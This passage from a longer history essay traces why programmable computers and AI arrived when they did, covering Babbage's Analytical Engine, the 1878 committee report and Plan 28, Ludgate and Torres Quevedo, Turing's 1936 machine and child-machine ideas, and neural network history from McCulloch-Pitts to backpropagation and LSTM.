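The gear teeth did not have to be very good. The wheels in Babbage's engines are used for counting, so they move slowly and transmit little power. After each movement, a locking bar pushes any slightly misaligned wheel back into line. Robinson built models of some of the mechanisms from Meccano, a children's construction set, using bolt heads for teeth, and the models calculated correctly.

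The American engineer Len Shustek has tested this with even rougher parts. His 3D printer is accurate to about forty thousandths of an inch, some twenty times worse than Clement's work. In December 2024 his prototype of Babbage's carrying mechanism computed the Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it, up to 377. According to Shustek's post *It computes the Fibonacci sequence!* (2024), it ran at 157 milliseconds per digit, the fastest speed Babbage thought safe. It also jammed at times, and a microprocessor and electric motors replaced Babbage's barrels. Still, if plastic parts can add four-digit numbers at that speed, the accuracy of Clement's metal ones was probably not the main problem.

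### A design nobody could price

The Analytical Engine was a much bigger project than Difference Engine No. 2. In 1878, seven years after Babbage's death, the British Association for the Advancement of Science asked a committee whether anyone should build it. Its members included the mathematicians Arthur Cayley and William Clifford, and William Farr, a statistician whose office owned a difference engine. Henry Babbage showed them the papers and the surviving machinery.

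They admired what they saw. In the body of their report, on the Fourmilab site, they wrote that a successful engine might change computation as much as logarithms had in the seventeenth century. They did not object that the parts needed impossible accuracy. Their main trouble was that the design was not ready:

- Most of the drawings were not working drawings that a foundry or fitting shop could use, and the committee would not trust a design this complex until someone had made those.
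- Thousands of wheels would draw their power from one main shaft. The committee could not tell whether Babbage had dealt with the strain and wear this would cause.
- Babbage solved each mechanical problem first and simplified later, so it was hard to know whether a given drawing was final.

The committee could not estimate the cost either. Its members would have been surprised by any offer below £10,000, but not by one three or four times as high, with a considerable further sum for finishing the design. Even that range may have been low. Babbage's thousand-column store needed 50,000 wheels, and at the Difference Engine's average of £1.36 a part, the wheels alone would have cost £68,000. Babbage had found that he could save money by pressing wheels out of hardened pewter in moulds instead of cutting them from bronze. He had also considered a smaller store of 200 columns with 25 wheels each,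 which needed a tenth as many wheels. The committee thought this would save metal but very little of the design work.

In twelve conclusions, which Ptak (2019) reprints, they described the engine as no more than "a theoretical possibility" and warned that it might need further invention. They advised the Association, "not without reluctance", to take no steps to build it. Ten years later Henry Babbage told the same Association that someone would complete such an engine one day. By 1910 he had built part of a mill.

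The committee's advice supports the second explanation, particularly the part about management. Babbage had spent more than thirty years on the Analytical Engine without producing a design whose cost a sponsor could estimate. Money would not have solved that unless it had also paid for someone to make him stop revising the design.

### Where the Plan 28 reconstruction stands

The same gaps still hold up efforts to build the engine. Doron Swade, who had led the Difference Engine No. 2 project, and the programmer John Graham-Cumming launched Plan 28 in 2010 to build it, Deutsche Welle reported. Their first difficulty was understanding the design. Babbage left some 300 drawings and 2,200 sheets in a private notation for describing mechanisms, and Swade (2016) wrote in *Spring 2016 report to the Computer Conservation Society* that the team could not get a consistent account of the engine from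 the drawings alone.

Robinson then spent years going through the whole archive, often alone. By 2025 his description ran to more than 150,000 words. Swade (2025), in *Analytical Engine Project Report*, thought it could finally settle which version to build. Robinson had also simulated the engine's method of division. After he fixed a few small bugs, the simulation passed random tests equivalent to about five years of continuous cranking.

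The team is now concentrating on Plan 27, which Babbage was working on in 1841. He drew the parts that hold, move and calculate with numbers in great detail, but he did not design the frame or most of the linkages that connect the moving parts to the controls. Robinson explains that the frame alone is difficult because the calculating section stands more than seven feet high, and its long vertical shafts would bend without support along their length. If builders put all the supporting plates in first, they cannot get the wheels in afterwards, so they will have to assemble plates and wheels together, layer by layer. They will also have to work out how to reach a broken part in the middle. Difference Engine No. 2 avoided the problem because its shafts needed support in only three places, and Babbage had designed its frame completely.

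The frame for the control section has to wait until Robinson has worked out the linkages and tested them in simulation. As of November 2026, construction of the full machine had not begun. *Building the World's First Computer* (Shustek, 2024) gives the project's estimate as 15 to 20 years and $20 million to $40 million. Shustek has proposed first building a simpler engine based on Babbage's ideas but not on any single plan. By April 2026 his prototype could move four digits and a sign from the mill to the store and back (*reading and writing 4 digits plus sign*, 2026), but dozens of its mechanisms still needed exact adjustment before each run.

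None of this work has revealed a reason why the Analytical Engine could not run. The simulated division is good evidence that the logic was sound, but a simulation of the arithmetic could not have revealed problems with friction, strain or wear, which worried the 1878 committee most.

### Did anyone need one?

Demand is easier to judge for difference engines, because people did build some. Georg Scheutz, a Swedish printer, read about Babbage's machine in 1834, and he and his son Edvard finished a full-size version in 1853. It was cruder than Babbage's and cost far less. One Scheutz engine went to the Dudley Observatory in Albany, New York, and another to the London office that registered births and deaths, where Farr worked. *Babbage's Expectations for his Engines* (Wilkes, 1991) says that both did what their makers intended but did not transform table-making as Babbage had hoped. By the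 late 1920s, table-makers were getting the same results from ordinary commercial calculating and accounting machines.

This also counts against the first explanation, since two Swedes with modest means built a working difference engine in the 1850s, and it supports the third. A table needs calculating only once, and a publisher can then reprint it for decades, so a few machines and some clerks could supply the whole market.

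We can learn less about the Analytical Engine from the Scheutz engines, because it could do many things they could not. The 1878 committee had no doubt that the Analytical Engine would be useful, but it also named two specialised machines that might be worth building instead. One would multiply, which the committee said public and private offices badly wanted. The other would help solve large sets of simultaneous equations, which was slow and very expensive by hand. The customers for these machines wanted particular kinds of arithmetic at a moderate price, and nobody was asking for a general-purpose machine of unknown price.

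The customers who eventually paid for general-purpose machines had much more to calculate. In the Second World War the US Army needed firing tables for its guns faster than people with desk calculators could produce them, so it paid for ENIAC. Weak demand therefore explains a good deal of the gap, but demand depended partly on cost, because people would have found more uses for a cheaper engine.

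### Ludgate and Torres Quevedo

Two inventors took up Babbage's idea before the First World War. *From Analytical Engine to Electronic Digital Computer* (Randell, 1982) describes how little record survived of the first, Percy Ludgate. An archivist told Randell that by all normal criteria Ludgate had never existed. A librarian then rang every Ludgate in the Dublin telephone directory and found Percy's niece.

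Ludgate was a Dublin clerk, later an accountant, who designed an "analytical machine" in his spare time and published a description in 1909. It would have stored 192 twenty-digit numbers on sliding rods instead of wheels. It would have read its instructions from a perforated paper tape, and could have skipped forwards or backwards along the tape depending on a result. The whole machine would have filled about eight cubic feet, roughly the size of a small refrigerator.

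Ludgate's way of multiplying was new. Each digit had an index number, and the machine added the index numbers instead of multiplying the digits. To multiply 3 by 4, it added their index numbers, 7 and 2, to get 9, which was the index number of 12. Ludgate expected the machine to multiply two twenty-digit numbers in about six seconds. He does not seem to have tried to build it. He died in 1922, aged 39, and nobody has found his drawings.

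It is unclear how much Babbage influenced Ludgate. Ludgate's 1909 paper refers readers to Lovelace's Notes, Babbage's memoir and the 1878 report, so he knew of the Analytical Engine by then. But Ludgate's machine works so differently from Babbage's that Randell considers much of it entirely original.

In a 1913 essay, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo told the history of Babbage's two engines. He took the unbuilt Analytical Engine as a challenge, because he thought electricity could work where gears had failed. The essay includes a full design for a machine that would calculate a × (y − z)² for one set of values after another. A pattern of metal contacts on a rotating cylinder would control the machine. It could also compare two numbers, and its next step would depend on the result.

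Torres had already built an automaton in 1911 that could play the chess ending of king and rook against king, moving its own pieces. In 1920 he showed a calculator in Paris that took commands from a typewriter and typed back the answers. He wanted to demonstrate a principle and did not intend to sell it. Randell believes he could have built a general-purpose computer more than twenty years early if the need, the motivation and the money had been there.

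The idea of a programmable computer came back at least twice, with Ludgate and Torres. Both men understood the concept but stopped well short of a full machine. Ludgate had no backer. Torres could probably have found one, but he had no customer.

### Did a practical computer need vacuum tubes?

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, favours the fourth explanation. He argues that an invention counts only when it is practical, and that a big enough difference in speed can determine whether it is. The Harvard Mark I used relays (switches worked by electromagnets) and motor-driven wheels. ENIAC, finished only a year later, had more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, which can switch a current on and off without moving parts. It multiplied over 2,000 times as fast as the Mark I and divided about 600 times as fast. Crawford concludes that a practical computer could not have existed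 before 1907, the year of the first tube that could amplify a signal. He also writes that no one could have built Babbage's machine with the technology of the day.

One of Crawford's readers asked how he knew that the Analytical Engine had to wait for later technology. Crawford replied that people could barely get computers to work with electromechanical parts in the 1930s, so a serious machine a hundred years earlier seemed impossible. The reader called this circular, because Crawford was using the Analytical Engine as an example of an invention that had to wait, and his reason for thinking so was that such inventions generally do. The reader also pointed out that people had called the Difference Engine infeasible for a century, until the museum built one.

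Nobody has shown whether the Analytical Engine was feasible. The Difference Engine built in 1991 can't settle the question, because it has no store, mill or cards. But we can check whether programmable machines without vacuum tubes were useful.

| Machine | Date | Main parts | Time to multiply | Built? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical Engine | 1840 design | Toothed wheels | Up to 3 minutes (20 digits) | No |
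| Ludgate's machine | 1909 design | Sliding rods | About 6 seconds (20 digits) | No |
| Z3 | 1941 | Relays | About 3 seconds (4 to 5 digits) | Yes |
| Harvard Mark I | 1944 | Relays and motor-driven wheels | About 6 seconds (23 digits) | Yes |
| ENIAC | 1945 | Vacuum tubes | Under 0.003 seconds (10 digits) | Yes |

Konrad Zuse, a German engineer, built the Z3 in Berlin from more than 2,000 relays. It read its instructions from punched film. Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist, persuaded IBM to build the Mark I, which held its numbers on rotating wheels, much as Babbage's store would have. Both machines worked, and neither used vacuum tubes, so a programmable computer could be built without them.

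These machines seem to have mattered more than Crawford might allow. He could argue that they worked but made little difference, since ENIAC could calculate the path of a shell over 2,000 times as fast as a person with a desk calculator, and by his reckoning the Mark I was probably not much faster than a person. But the Mark I could run day and night, and Harvard kept using it until 1959, long after electronic machines had overtaken it. The Analytical Engine would have been about thirty times slower than the Mark I, but it would have had weaker competition. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers on paper takes 400 small multiplications and a lot of adding, and few people could do that in three minutes without a mistake.

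Relays are also too old to fit the fourth explanation. Telegraph engineers were using them by the 1840s, about a century before Zuse made them the main component of the Z3. The lack of a fast switch explains why computers did not change the world before 1945, but not why nobody built a slow computer. Weak demand and the lack of a finished, affordable design explain that better.

For a forecaster, the length of the relevant delay depends on which explanation is right. If computers had to wait for vacuum tubes, it is at most the 38 years from 1907 to ENIAC. If a slow machine was possible all along, the whole delay was real, but it mostly reflects how long it took to find someone who would pay for one.

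### What the later builders knew of Babbage

Babbage's name was fairly well known to the people who built the first computers. In 1936 Vannevar Bush, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave a lecture on calculating devices that cited the collection of papers Henry Babbage had published in 1889. Bush suggested that a central controller could make a set of IBM punched-card machines work together as "a close approach to Babbage's large conception". The next year Aiken began pressing IBM to build something very similar, and he mentioned Babbage in his proposal. But Zuse had not heard of Babbage when he designed his first machines.

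Bush then started what Randell believes was the first project anywhere to build an electronic digital computer. His team made working electronic counters and expected the machine to multiply six-digit numbers in a fifth of a second. The project ended in early 1942, when its engineer left to work on the atomic bomb. An MIT student drew on the project for a thesis that year, and one of ENIAC's designers later said the thesis had prompted their proposal to keep data and instructions on a magnetic disk. This loosely connects Babbage to the stored-program computer, though ENIAC's builders had plenty of other sources.

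Torres had little effect on later machines, and Ludgate had almost none. Randell found that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1929 and 1940 mentioned Ludgate, but only as the designer of a difference engine. Ludgate's 1909 paper mattered once, in 1960, when a lawyer acting for IBM used it to help defeat a patent application Zuse had made in 1941.

Engineers could also know of Babbage without knowing his design. By 1840 he had worked out how a machine could choose its next step based on a result, and he described this in his memoir. Bush's machine could not do this, and neither could the Z3 or, at first, the Mark I. Few engineers seem to have read him closely enough to notice the idea, and nobody had yet deciphered his drawings.

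## What did Turing add to Babbage's idea?

Turing does not seem to have started from Babbage's work. Copeland (2004), in *The Essential Turing*, finds no trace of Babbage's influence in the 1936 paper, and nobody knows when Turing first heard of the Analytical Engine. Turing was working on the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which appears in the paper's title and which the German mathematician David Hilbert had made famous. The problem is whether there is a general method for determining if any given formula in a standard system of logic is provable. Someone who thought there was could try to find it, but Turing suspected there wasn't, and to prove that he needed an exact definition of a method.

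### A person with squared paper

Turing based his definition on what human computers did with pencil and paper. He imagined one working on squared paper, like a child's arithmetic book, and argued that a single long strip of squares would work as well. The person can use only a limited number of symbols, because with an unlimited number some would be too alike to tell apart. They can take in only a few squares at a glance. Few people can tell 999999999999999 from 9999999999999999 without counting. They also have a limited number of "states of mind", meaning what they need to remember about how far the work has got.

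"States of mind" sounds vague, so Turing offered a written note as a replacement. The person could stop after every step, forget everything, and rely on the note to explain how to do the next step and write the next note. The calculation would then depend only on the note and the strip of paper.

A Turing machine does the same job. It has an endless tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a limited number of states. The current state and the symbol under the scanner determine what happens next. The machine can print or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. This machine from the 1936 paper, with the states relabelled, prints 0 and 1 alternately for ever:

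| State | Symbol scanned | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Blank | Print 0, move right | b |
| b | Blank | Move right | c |
| c | Blank | Print 1, move right | d |
| d | Blank | Move right | a |

The machine starts in state a on a blank tape. It prints 0 and moves right, skips a square, prints 1, skips another square, and returns to state a. Turing left every other square free for rough notes, which this machine doesn't need. More complicated machines can act differently in the same state because they have a separate rule for each symbol the scanner might find.

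Turing admitted that any argument for his definition of computability ultimately had to appeal to intuition, but he also showed that his machines could compute π, e and many other familiar numbers. The American logician Alonzo Church had just published a very different definition of calculability, and Turing outlined a proof that the two were equivalent. That agreement is probably the best evidence that Turing's definition was right.

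### One machine for every table

A table of rules is itself a pattern of symbols, so it can be written on a tape. Turing wrote each state as a D followed by some A's (DA for the first state, DAA for the second) and each symbol as a D followed by some C's (D for a blank, DC for 0, DCC for 1). The first rule in the table above becomes DADDCRDAA, which means that when the machine is in state DA and scanning D, it prints DC, moves right (R) and goes to state DAA. Replacing each letter with a digit turns this into 313325311. The whole four-rule machine becomes a single 47-digit number.

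The universal machine has one fixed table of rules, but it can do different jobs when its tape holds descriptions of different machines. To imitate the four-rule machine, it starts with a description of that machine on its tape, along with a record of that machine's state (a) and the symbol it is scanning (a blank). It searches the description for the rule that begins with that state and symbol. It then writes a new record, in which the tape has a 0 on it, the state is b and the scanner is one square further along. It repeats this process for every step.

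Turing's table for the universal machine contained mistakes, as Lovelace's table for the Bernoulli numbers had, and he also had no machine to test it on. His colleague Donald Davies later corrected the mistakes, which did not affect the principle that one machine could do different jobs. Turing wrote in 1948 that the "office work" of programming would replace the engineering work of building a new machine for each job.

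### What no machine can decide

Some machines print digits for ever, as the four-rule machine does. Others get stuck, or keep moving without printing any more digits. Suppose someone had a tester that could read any machine's number and always report correctly whether that machine prints digits for ever. Turing showed that this leads to a contradiction:

1. We use the tester to build a new machine, H, which goes through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and tests each one.
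2. Whenever the tester approves a number, H imitates the machine with that number. H copies the first digit of the first approved machine, the second digit of the second, and so on.
3. Each of these jobs comes to an end, because an approved machine always produces another digit. H therefore prints digits for ever, and the tester must approve H's own number.
4. Say H's number is the hundredth that the tester approves. H now has to imitate itself until it reaches its own hundredth digit. But that digit is whatever this imitation produces, so the imitation has to start another imitation, and H never prints it.

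H would both print digits for ever and fail to do so. This contradiction means the tester cannot exist. Turing then proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a 0. He also showed how to write, for any given machine, a logical formula that is provable exactly when that machine prints a 0. A general method for recognising provable formulas would therefore also identify the machines that print a 0, which is impossible, so the answer to the decision problem is no.

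This rules out a single method that works in every case, but people can still settle particular cases. For example, anyone can see that the four-rule machine prints a 0 at its first step.

### What was new

Babbage supported his claims for the Analytical Engine with examples and ways around its limits. In 1936 Turing defined computation, which let him prove that a single machine can do everything the definition covers and that no such machine can solve certain well-defined problems. In 1950 he wrote that Babbage had "all the essential ideas" and described the Analytical Engine as universal. Copeland points out that nobody could have judged the Engine universal without Turing's 1936 paper, and Rojas's argument that it was universal relies on the Turing machine.

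Turing also treated programs as data. Babbage's strings of cards were a kind of tape, but the engine read them with separate machinery and kept its numbers in the store. The universal machine uses one scanner and one tape for both programs and data. One program can copy, translate or change another held in memory, and Turing's later plans for machines that learn depended on this.

### From the tape to Manchester

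Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose 1935 lecture had set Turing to work on the decision problem, recalled that Turing had said from the start that it would be interesting to build a universal machine. But a tape was too slow to be a practical memory. Turing later explained that if a problem needed three million entries, the machine would have to wind past about a million of them, on average, to reach the next one required.

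Presper Eckert, ENIAC's chief engineer, proposed storing digits as pulses of sound in a five-foot tube of mercury, a device already used in radar. The pulses took about a millisecond to reach the far end, where a circuit fed them back in. One tube could hold about a thousand binary digits. Eckert wanted to keep instructions in the tubes as well, because resetting ENIAC's plugs took too long and a card reader would have supplied instructions too slowly for the electronics.

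Two designs followed in 1945. The mathematician John von Neumann, a consultant to the ENIAC group, described ENIAC's planned successor in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. Later that year Turing, by then at the National Physical Laboratory in London, finished his proposal for the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE). According to *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*, von Neumann wrote little about programming or electronics, while Turing supplied circuit designs, sample programs and a cost estimate.

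The laboratory then progressed very slowly. It relied on Post Office engineers who were busy with the telephone system and could spare only two men. Turing left in 1948, and a small pilot version of the ACE did not run until May 1950. The two engineers built a large computer to one of his 1946 designs and had it running by early 1953. Copeland reasonably concludes that a better-organised laboratory could have had something close to the full ACE by the early 1950s. Poor management had also held up Babbage's engines, but this time other groups were building similar machines, so the delay did not hold up the field.

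Newman had moved to Manchester, where he had a £30,000 grant to develop a computer. The engineers Frederic Williams and Tom Kilburn worked out how to build one, storing the digits as patches of electric charge on the screen of a cathode ray tube. Williams said that neither of them had known "the first thing about computers" when they arrived, and that Newman explained how one worked. Their machine, the Baby, had room for about 1,100 binary digits. When it ran its tiny first program in June 1948, the ACE team laughed at the news. Turing soon joined the Manchester laboratory and designed the programming system for the Baby's larger successor.

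### Turing or von Neumann?

Copeland calls it a myth that von Neumann invented the stored-program computer, though many histories say he did. Some of Copeland's best evidence comes from von Neumann's own colleagues. Stanley Frankel, a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled that von Neumann had urged him to study Turing's paper and had credited Turing with the fundamental idea, apart from anything Babbage, Lovelace and others had anticipated. Von Neumann praised the paper in lectures and letters, and in 1946 he gave it to the engineers who were building his own computer at Princeton.

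Von Neumann clearly knew and admired Turing's theory, but it is less clear that the EDVAC design came from it. Frankel was writing in 1972, almost thirty years after the conversations, and von Neumann's reports on computer design do not cite Turing. Arthur Burks, who worked on ENIAC, said that Eckert and his colleague John Mauchly were planning a memory for both instructions and data before von Neumann arrived. Copeland accepts this, though he thinks they were far from the idea of a universal machine. Eckert and Mauchly were furious when the *First Draft* circulated under von Neumann's name alone.

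Most likely, Turing had the idea first and Eckert and Mauchly reached a practical version by another route. Von Neumann knew about both, worked out a usable set of instructions, and made the idea famous. Turing's influence is easier to trace at Manchester, through Newman, although Newman had also read the *First Draft* and borrowed at least one feature typical of the EDVAC.

Engineers would probably have put programs into electronic memory in the 1940s even without Turing's paper. But they would not have had his proof that a few simple operations are enough for any computation, which gave designers a reason to replace special circuits with instructions. Turing did this throughout his design for the ACE. For example, it would have converted numbers between binary and decimal with a program that took up two extra mercury tubes, instead of with a purpose-built converter.

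The twelve years between the paper and the Baby are a poor guide for forecasters estimating how long it takes to turn a theory into a machine, because the pace depended largely on wartime work on radar and electronics.

### Networks that learn

While designing the ACE, Turing told the cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby that he was more interested in modelling the brain than in practical computing. A brain may learn by growing new connections between nerve cells. A universal machine could imitate that growth by changing only the data in its memory, not its wiring.

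Turing developed this in *Intelligent Machinery*, his 1948 report for the National Physical Laboratory. The laboratory's director called it a schoolboy's essay. It was not published until 1968, according to Copeland, or 1970, according to Brooks.

The report describes networks of simple units wired together at random. Each unit has two inputs and sends out a 0 if both are 1, and a 1 otherwise. Turing thought these networks were about the simplest model of a nervous system, and suggested that a newborn baby's cortex is similar. He put a switch on every connection so that a teacher could train the network by blocking some connections and opening others until it did something useful.

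Setting every switch by hand would take a lot of work, so Turing also looked at machines with only two inputs for training, one for pleasure and one for pain. A pleasure signal tended to make the machine keep doing what it was doing, while a pain signal disrupted that behaviour and made it try something else at random. According to the report's abstract, he trained one machine until its organisation was similar to that of the ACE.

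Turing claimed that a large enough network with switches could do any job, including the work of a universal machine with limited memory. Copeland points out that this is false for the switches Turing described, which reverse every signal they let through. No network of that kind can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is a 1. The mistake is small, because switches that pass signals unchanged would solve the problem.

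A bigger limitation was that Turing did all this with pencil and paper. Once he had a computer at Manchester, he used it to study biological growth and seems never to have simulated a network on it. Two researchers at MIT who did not know about his work ran the first such simulations in 1954, with up to 128 artificial neurons. Modern neural networks descend from their work and other later research, so Turing anticipated the approach but did little to bring it about.

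Turing also considered what a machine with a brain but almost no body might learn, and listed games, languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive because it was the most human, but that it probably depended too much on senses and movement. ChatGPT's developers avoided this dependence by training it on enormous amounts of text.

### The imitation game and the child machine

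In his 1950 paper, Turing wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, because answering it by how people normally use the words would have meant taking an opinion poll. His imitation game starts with an interrogator who questions a man and a woman in another room by teleprinter and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

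Typed messages keep appearance and voice out of the test, while the questions can be about almost anything. Turing acknowledged that the game is unfair to a machine that thinks well but not in a human way, but he replied that this would not matter if a machine could play it successfully. A pass therefore counts for much more than a failure. Someone who believes that thinking requires consciousness may not accept even a pass. Turing answered that we have only behaviour to go on when we decide that other people think. This is a fair point about evidence, but other people, unlike machines, also have bodies and brains similar to ours.

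The paper is best known for the game and for its predictions with dates attached, but it also contains a plan for building a machine that could play the game. Turing estimated that he could write about a thousand binary digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need some fifty years to write the billion digits he thought necessary, even if they never threw any work away. He wanted a faster method, so he suggested writing a much simpler program that imitated a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it.

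Turing compared the search for a good child program to evolution, with the experimenter choosing which variations to keep. He hoped this would be quicker than natural selection, because an experimenter who found a weakness could often think of a fix. He also expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine.

### Can a machine originate anything?

Lovelace had written that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing answered this several times, starting with a 1947 lecture that Copeland reprints. He agreed that people had so far used computers only for jobs they had thought out in detail, but he argued that a program could change its own instructions as it ran, until its programmers no longer recognised them and the machine got its results by much better methods. He compared this to a pupil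 who learns much from a master but adds much more by his own work. In 1948 he added that a teacher does not get credit for a pupil's discoveries.

In 1950 Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had lacked evidence that machines could learn. He then considered two other versions of her objection. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from what others taught them. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise us. Machines often surprised him, he said, because people who know a set of facts do not automatically know everything that follows from them.

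The reply about surprise is the weakest, since dice can surprise us too, and a programmer may be surprised only because of a careless mistake. The reply does show that knowing a machine's instructions is different from knowing what it will do. Turing's 1936 proof supports this, since there is no general method for telling from a machine's complete table of rules whether it will ever print a 0.

The comparison with a pupil is much better because it addresses the phrase "know how to order". A programmer can know how to order a machine to learn without knowing how to do what it eventually learns. The programmer still chose the method of learning and the teacher chose the lessons, but parents and teachers do much the same for children. We can't deny originality to machines for this reason without also denying it to people.

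Turing's reply therefore refutes the general claim that no machine can originate anything. Lovelace may still have been right about the engine she described, which had no learning program. Turing had no convincing learning program either. He reported teaching one child machine a few things, but said his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

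## Why did working AI take some seventy years after Turing?

Turing's child machine needed a method of learning, a computer fast enough to run it, and plenty of material to learn from. Somebody also had to pay for the research while it produced few results. These things arrived decades apart. ChatGPT came out of work on neural networks that began five years before the Manchester Baby ran. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, describes that work as sixty years in the making.

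### From the 1943 neuron to the perceptron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of a nerve cell. The model cell adds up its inputs and fires if the total reaches a threshold. With two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, a cell with a threshold of 2 fires only when both are 1, and a cell with a threshold of 1 fires when either is 1. Networks of these cells could carry out any operation in simple logic, but someone had to choose every connection because the model had no working method of learning.

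The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt supplied one with the perceptron, which the University of Waterloo's *A brief history of deep learning* dates to 1957. A perceptron multiplies each input by a number called a weight before adding them up, and a simple rule changes the weights after every wrong answer. Suppose it has to learn to fire when either input is on, with a threshold of 1 and both weights starting at 0:

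1. The trainer switches on only the first input. The total is 0, so the perceptron fails to fire. The rule adds 1 to the weight of the input that was on, which makes the weights 1 and 0.
2. The trainer switches on only the second input. The total is 0 again, and the same correction makes the weights 1 and 1.
3. The four possible combinations of inputs now give totals of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the perceptron gets all of them right.

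Around the same time, Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff at Stanford University were training similar cells to reduce noise on phone lines, according to McKinsey's *Deep learning's origins and pioneers*. Their rule made bigger corrections for bigger errors, as later methods do. Both rules worked for a single layer of adjustable weights, but nobody had a good way to train several layers, where the output of some cells becomes the input of others.

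### What the 1969 critique proved

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these devices could not do. Its best-known example is a cell that should fire when exactly one of its two inputs is on, a function that Turing's networks of reversing switches could not compute either.

The proof starts with a cell whose weights are a and b and whose threshold is t. The cell must not fire when both inputs are off, so t is more than 0. It must fire when either input alone is on, so a and b are each at least t. Then a + b is at least 2t, which is more than t, so the cell wrongly fires when both inputs are on.

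A second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, one cell fires if at least one input is on, and another fires only if both are. An output cell gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, with a threshold of 1. It fires only when exactly one input is on, because the two signals cancel when both are. Minsky and Papert knew this, but the perceptron's rule could not train the first layer, because a wrong output did not show which of that layer's cells had caused it.

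Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)* lists a second objection from Minsky and Papert, that computers were not powerful enough for large networks. Histories usually concentrate on the first objection and blame the book for more than a decade of neglect, but the second proved more serious. Researchers found a training rule within a year, though hardly anyone noticed, and it took another forty years for computers to become powerful enough.

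### Rules instead of learning

By then, most AI researchers had chosen instead to write knowledge down as rules. This suited the computers they had. A machine can apply a rule such as "if the patient has this symptom and that test result, suspect this infection" in a few operations, but learning the same thing from examples may take millions.

Some of the resulting programs, known as expert systems, were very good at narrow jobs. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to recommend treatments for serious infections. Outside experts rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own specialists. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to choose the parts for customers' orders, and estimated that the program saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year.

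The approach had two weaknesses. First, the number of possibilities grew much faster than computing power. A program that has 30 options at each step and looks six steps ahead has to consider 729 million sequences. Second, people know far more than they can write down. An engineer can list the rules for matching cables to cabinets, but nobody can list those for recognising a cat or following a joke. Each new rule may also conflict with the old ones.

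Funding then collapsed twice, in periods that people in the field call AI winters. American agencies largely stopped paying for machine translation after a critical report in 1966. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had not delivered what researchers had promised, and most British universities lost their funding for AI research. The US military's research agency, DARPA, also cut its spending at about the same time. Money returned in the 1980s with expert systems, but companies found them expensive to maintain. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, and DARPA cut its spending again.

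The collapses discouraged people from entering the field and did some harm to neural network research. But the first came when computers were far too slow for learning, and the second mostly hit the rule-based approach, at a time when neural networks were regaining popularity. The rule-based approach probably delayed progress more than the collapses did, because it attracted most of the talented researchers for thirty years. Choosing it was reasonable when computers were small, so hardware was partly responsible for this delay too.

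### Sending the error backwards

Backpropagation is the training rule that Minsky and Papert had found missing. It calculates how much each weight contributed to an error, starting at the output and going back through the layers.

A network with two weights in a row can show how backpropagation works. Suppose the input is 1, the first weight is 2 and the second is 3, so the output is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. The right answer is 5, so the output is too high by 1. The second weight multiplies a signal of 2, so a small change in that weight changes the output by twice as much. A small change in the first weight changes the output by three times as much, because the second weight triples it. Backpropagation multiplies the error by these figures and lowers each weight by a small fraction of the result. If that fraction is one hundredth, the first weight falls by 0.03 to 1.97 and the second by 0.02 to 2.98.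 The output is then about 5.87, and repeating the process brings it steadily closer to 5.

A trainer could measure how each weight affects the network's error by changing one weight at a time and running the network again, but a network with a million weights would need a million runs. Backpropagation calculates all these effects with one forward pass and one backward pass, and the backward pass takes only about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.

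David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made backpropagation famous in 1986, but others had found it earlier. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) credits the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa, who published it in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors, and Paul Werbos, who applied it to neural networks in 1982. Schmidhuber runs a rival research group and has spent years disputing who deserves credit, but the dates are sound. For sixteen years, then, the field had a solution that most of its members did not know about. This is the clearest case in this history of a delay that better communication could have shortened.

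### Reading zip codes

An ordinary network treats every part of a picture separately, so if it learns to recognise a stroke in the top left corner, it has to learn the same stroke again for the bottom right. A convolutional network applies one small set of weights to every part of the picture, so it needs far fewer weights and can recognise the stroke wherever it appears. Kunihiko Fukushima built an early version in 1980, the Neocognitron, which could recognise handwritten characters, according to course notes from UOIT, a Canadian university.

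In 1989 Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories combined this design with backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. Their network had 9,760 adjustable numbers. They trained it for three days on 7,291 images, each 16 pixels square, and it misread 5 per cent of the digits in a test. By the late 1990s, banks were using its successors to read several million cheques a day.

So the main parts of AlexNet were in place 23 years before AlexNet, but two problems kept researchers from building bigger networks. Error signals often faded on their way back through the layers because the usual kind of cell multiplied them by a quarter at most, which leaves less than one part in 65,000 after eight layers. Researchers also had small collections of examples and slow machines. Simpler statistical methods often did just as well under those limits, so many researchers left neural networks.

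The work of Schmidhuber's own group shows how slow computers could delay an idea's success. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published the LSTM, a network that handles sequences such as speech and handwriting and keeps its error signals from fading. According to Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), the LSTM first won an official pattern-recognition contest in 2009, on the faster computers then available. His student Alex Graves had also improved the training, so slow hardware doesn't fully explain the twelve-year delay.

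### The missing pictures and the missing chips

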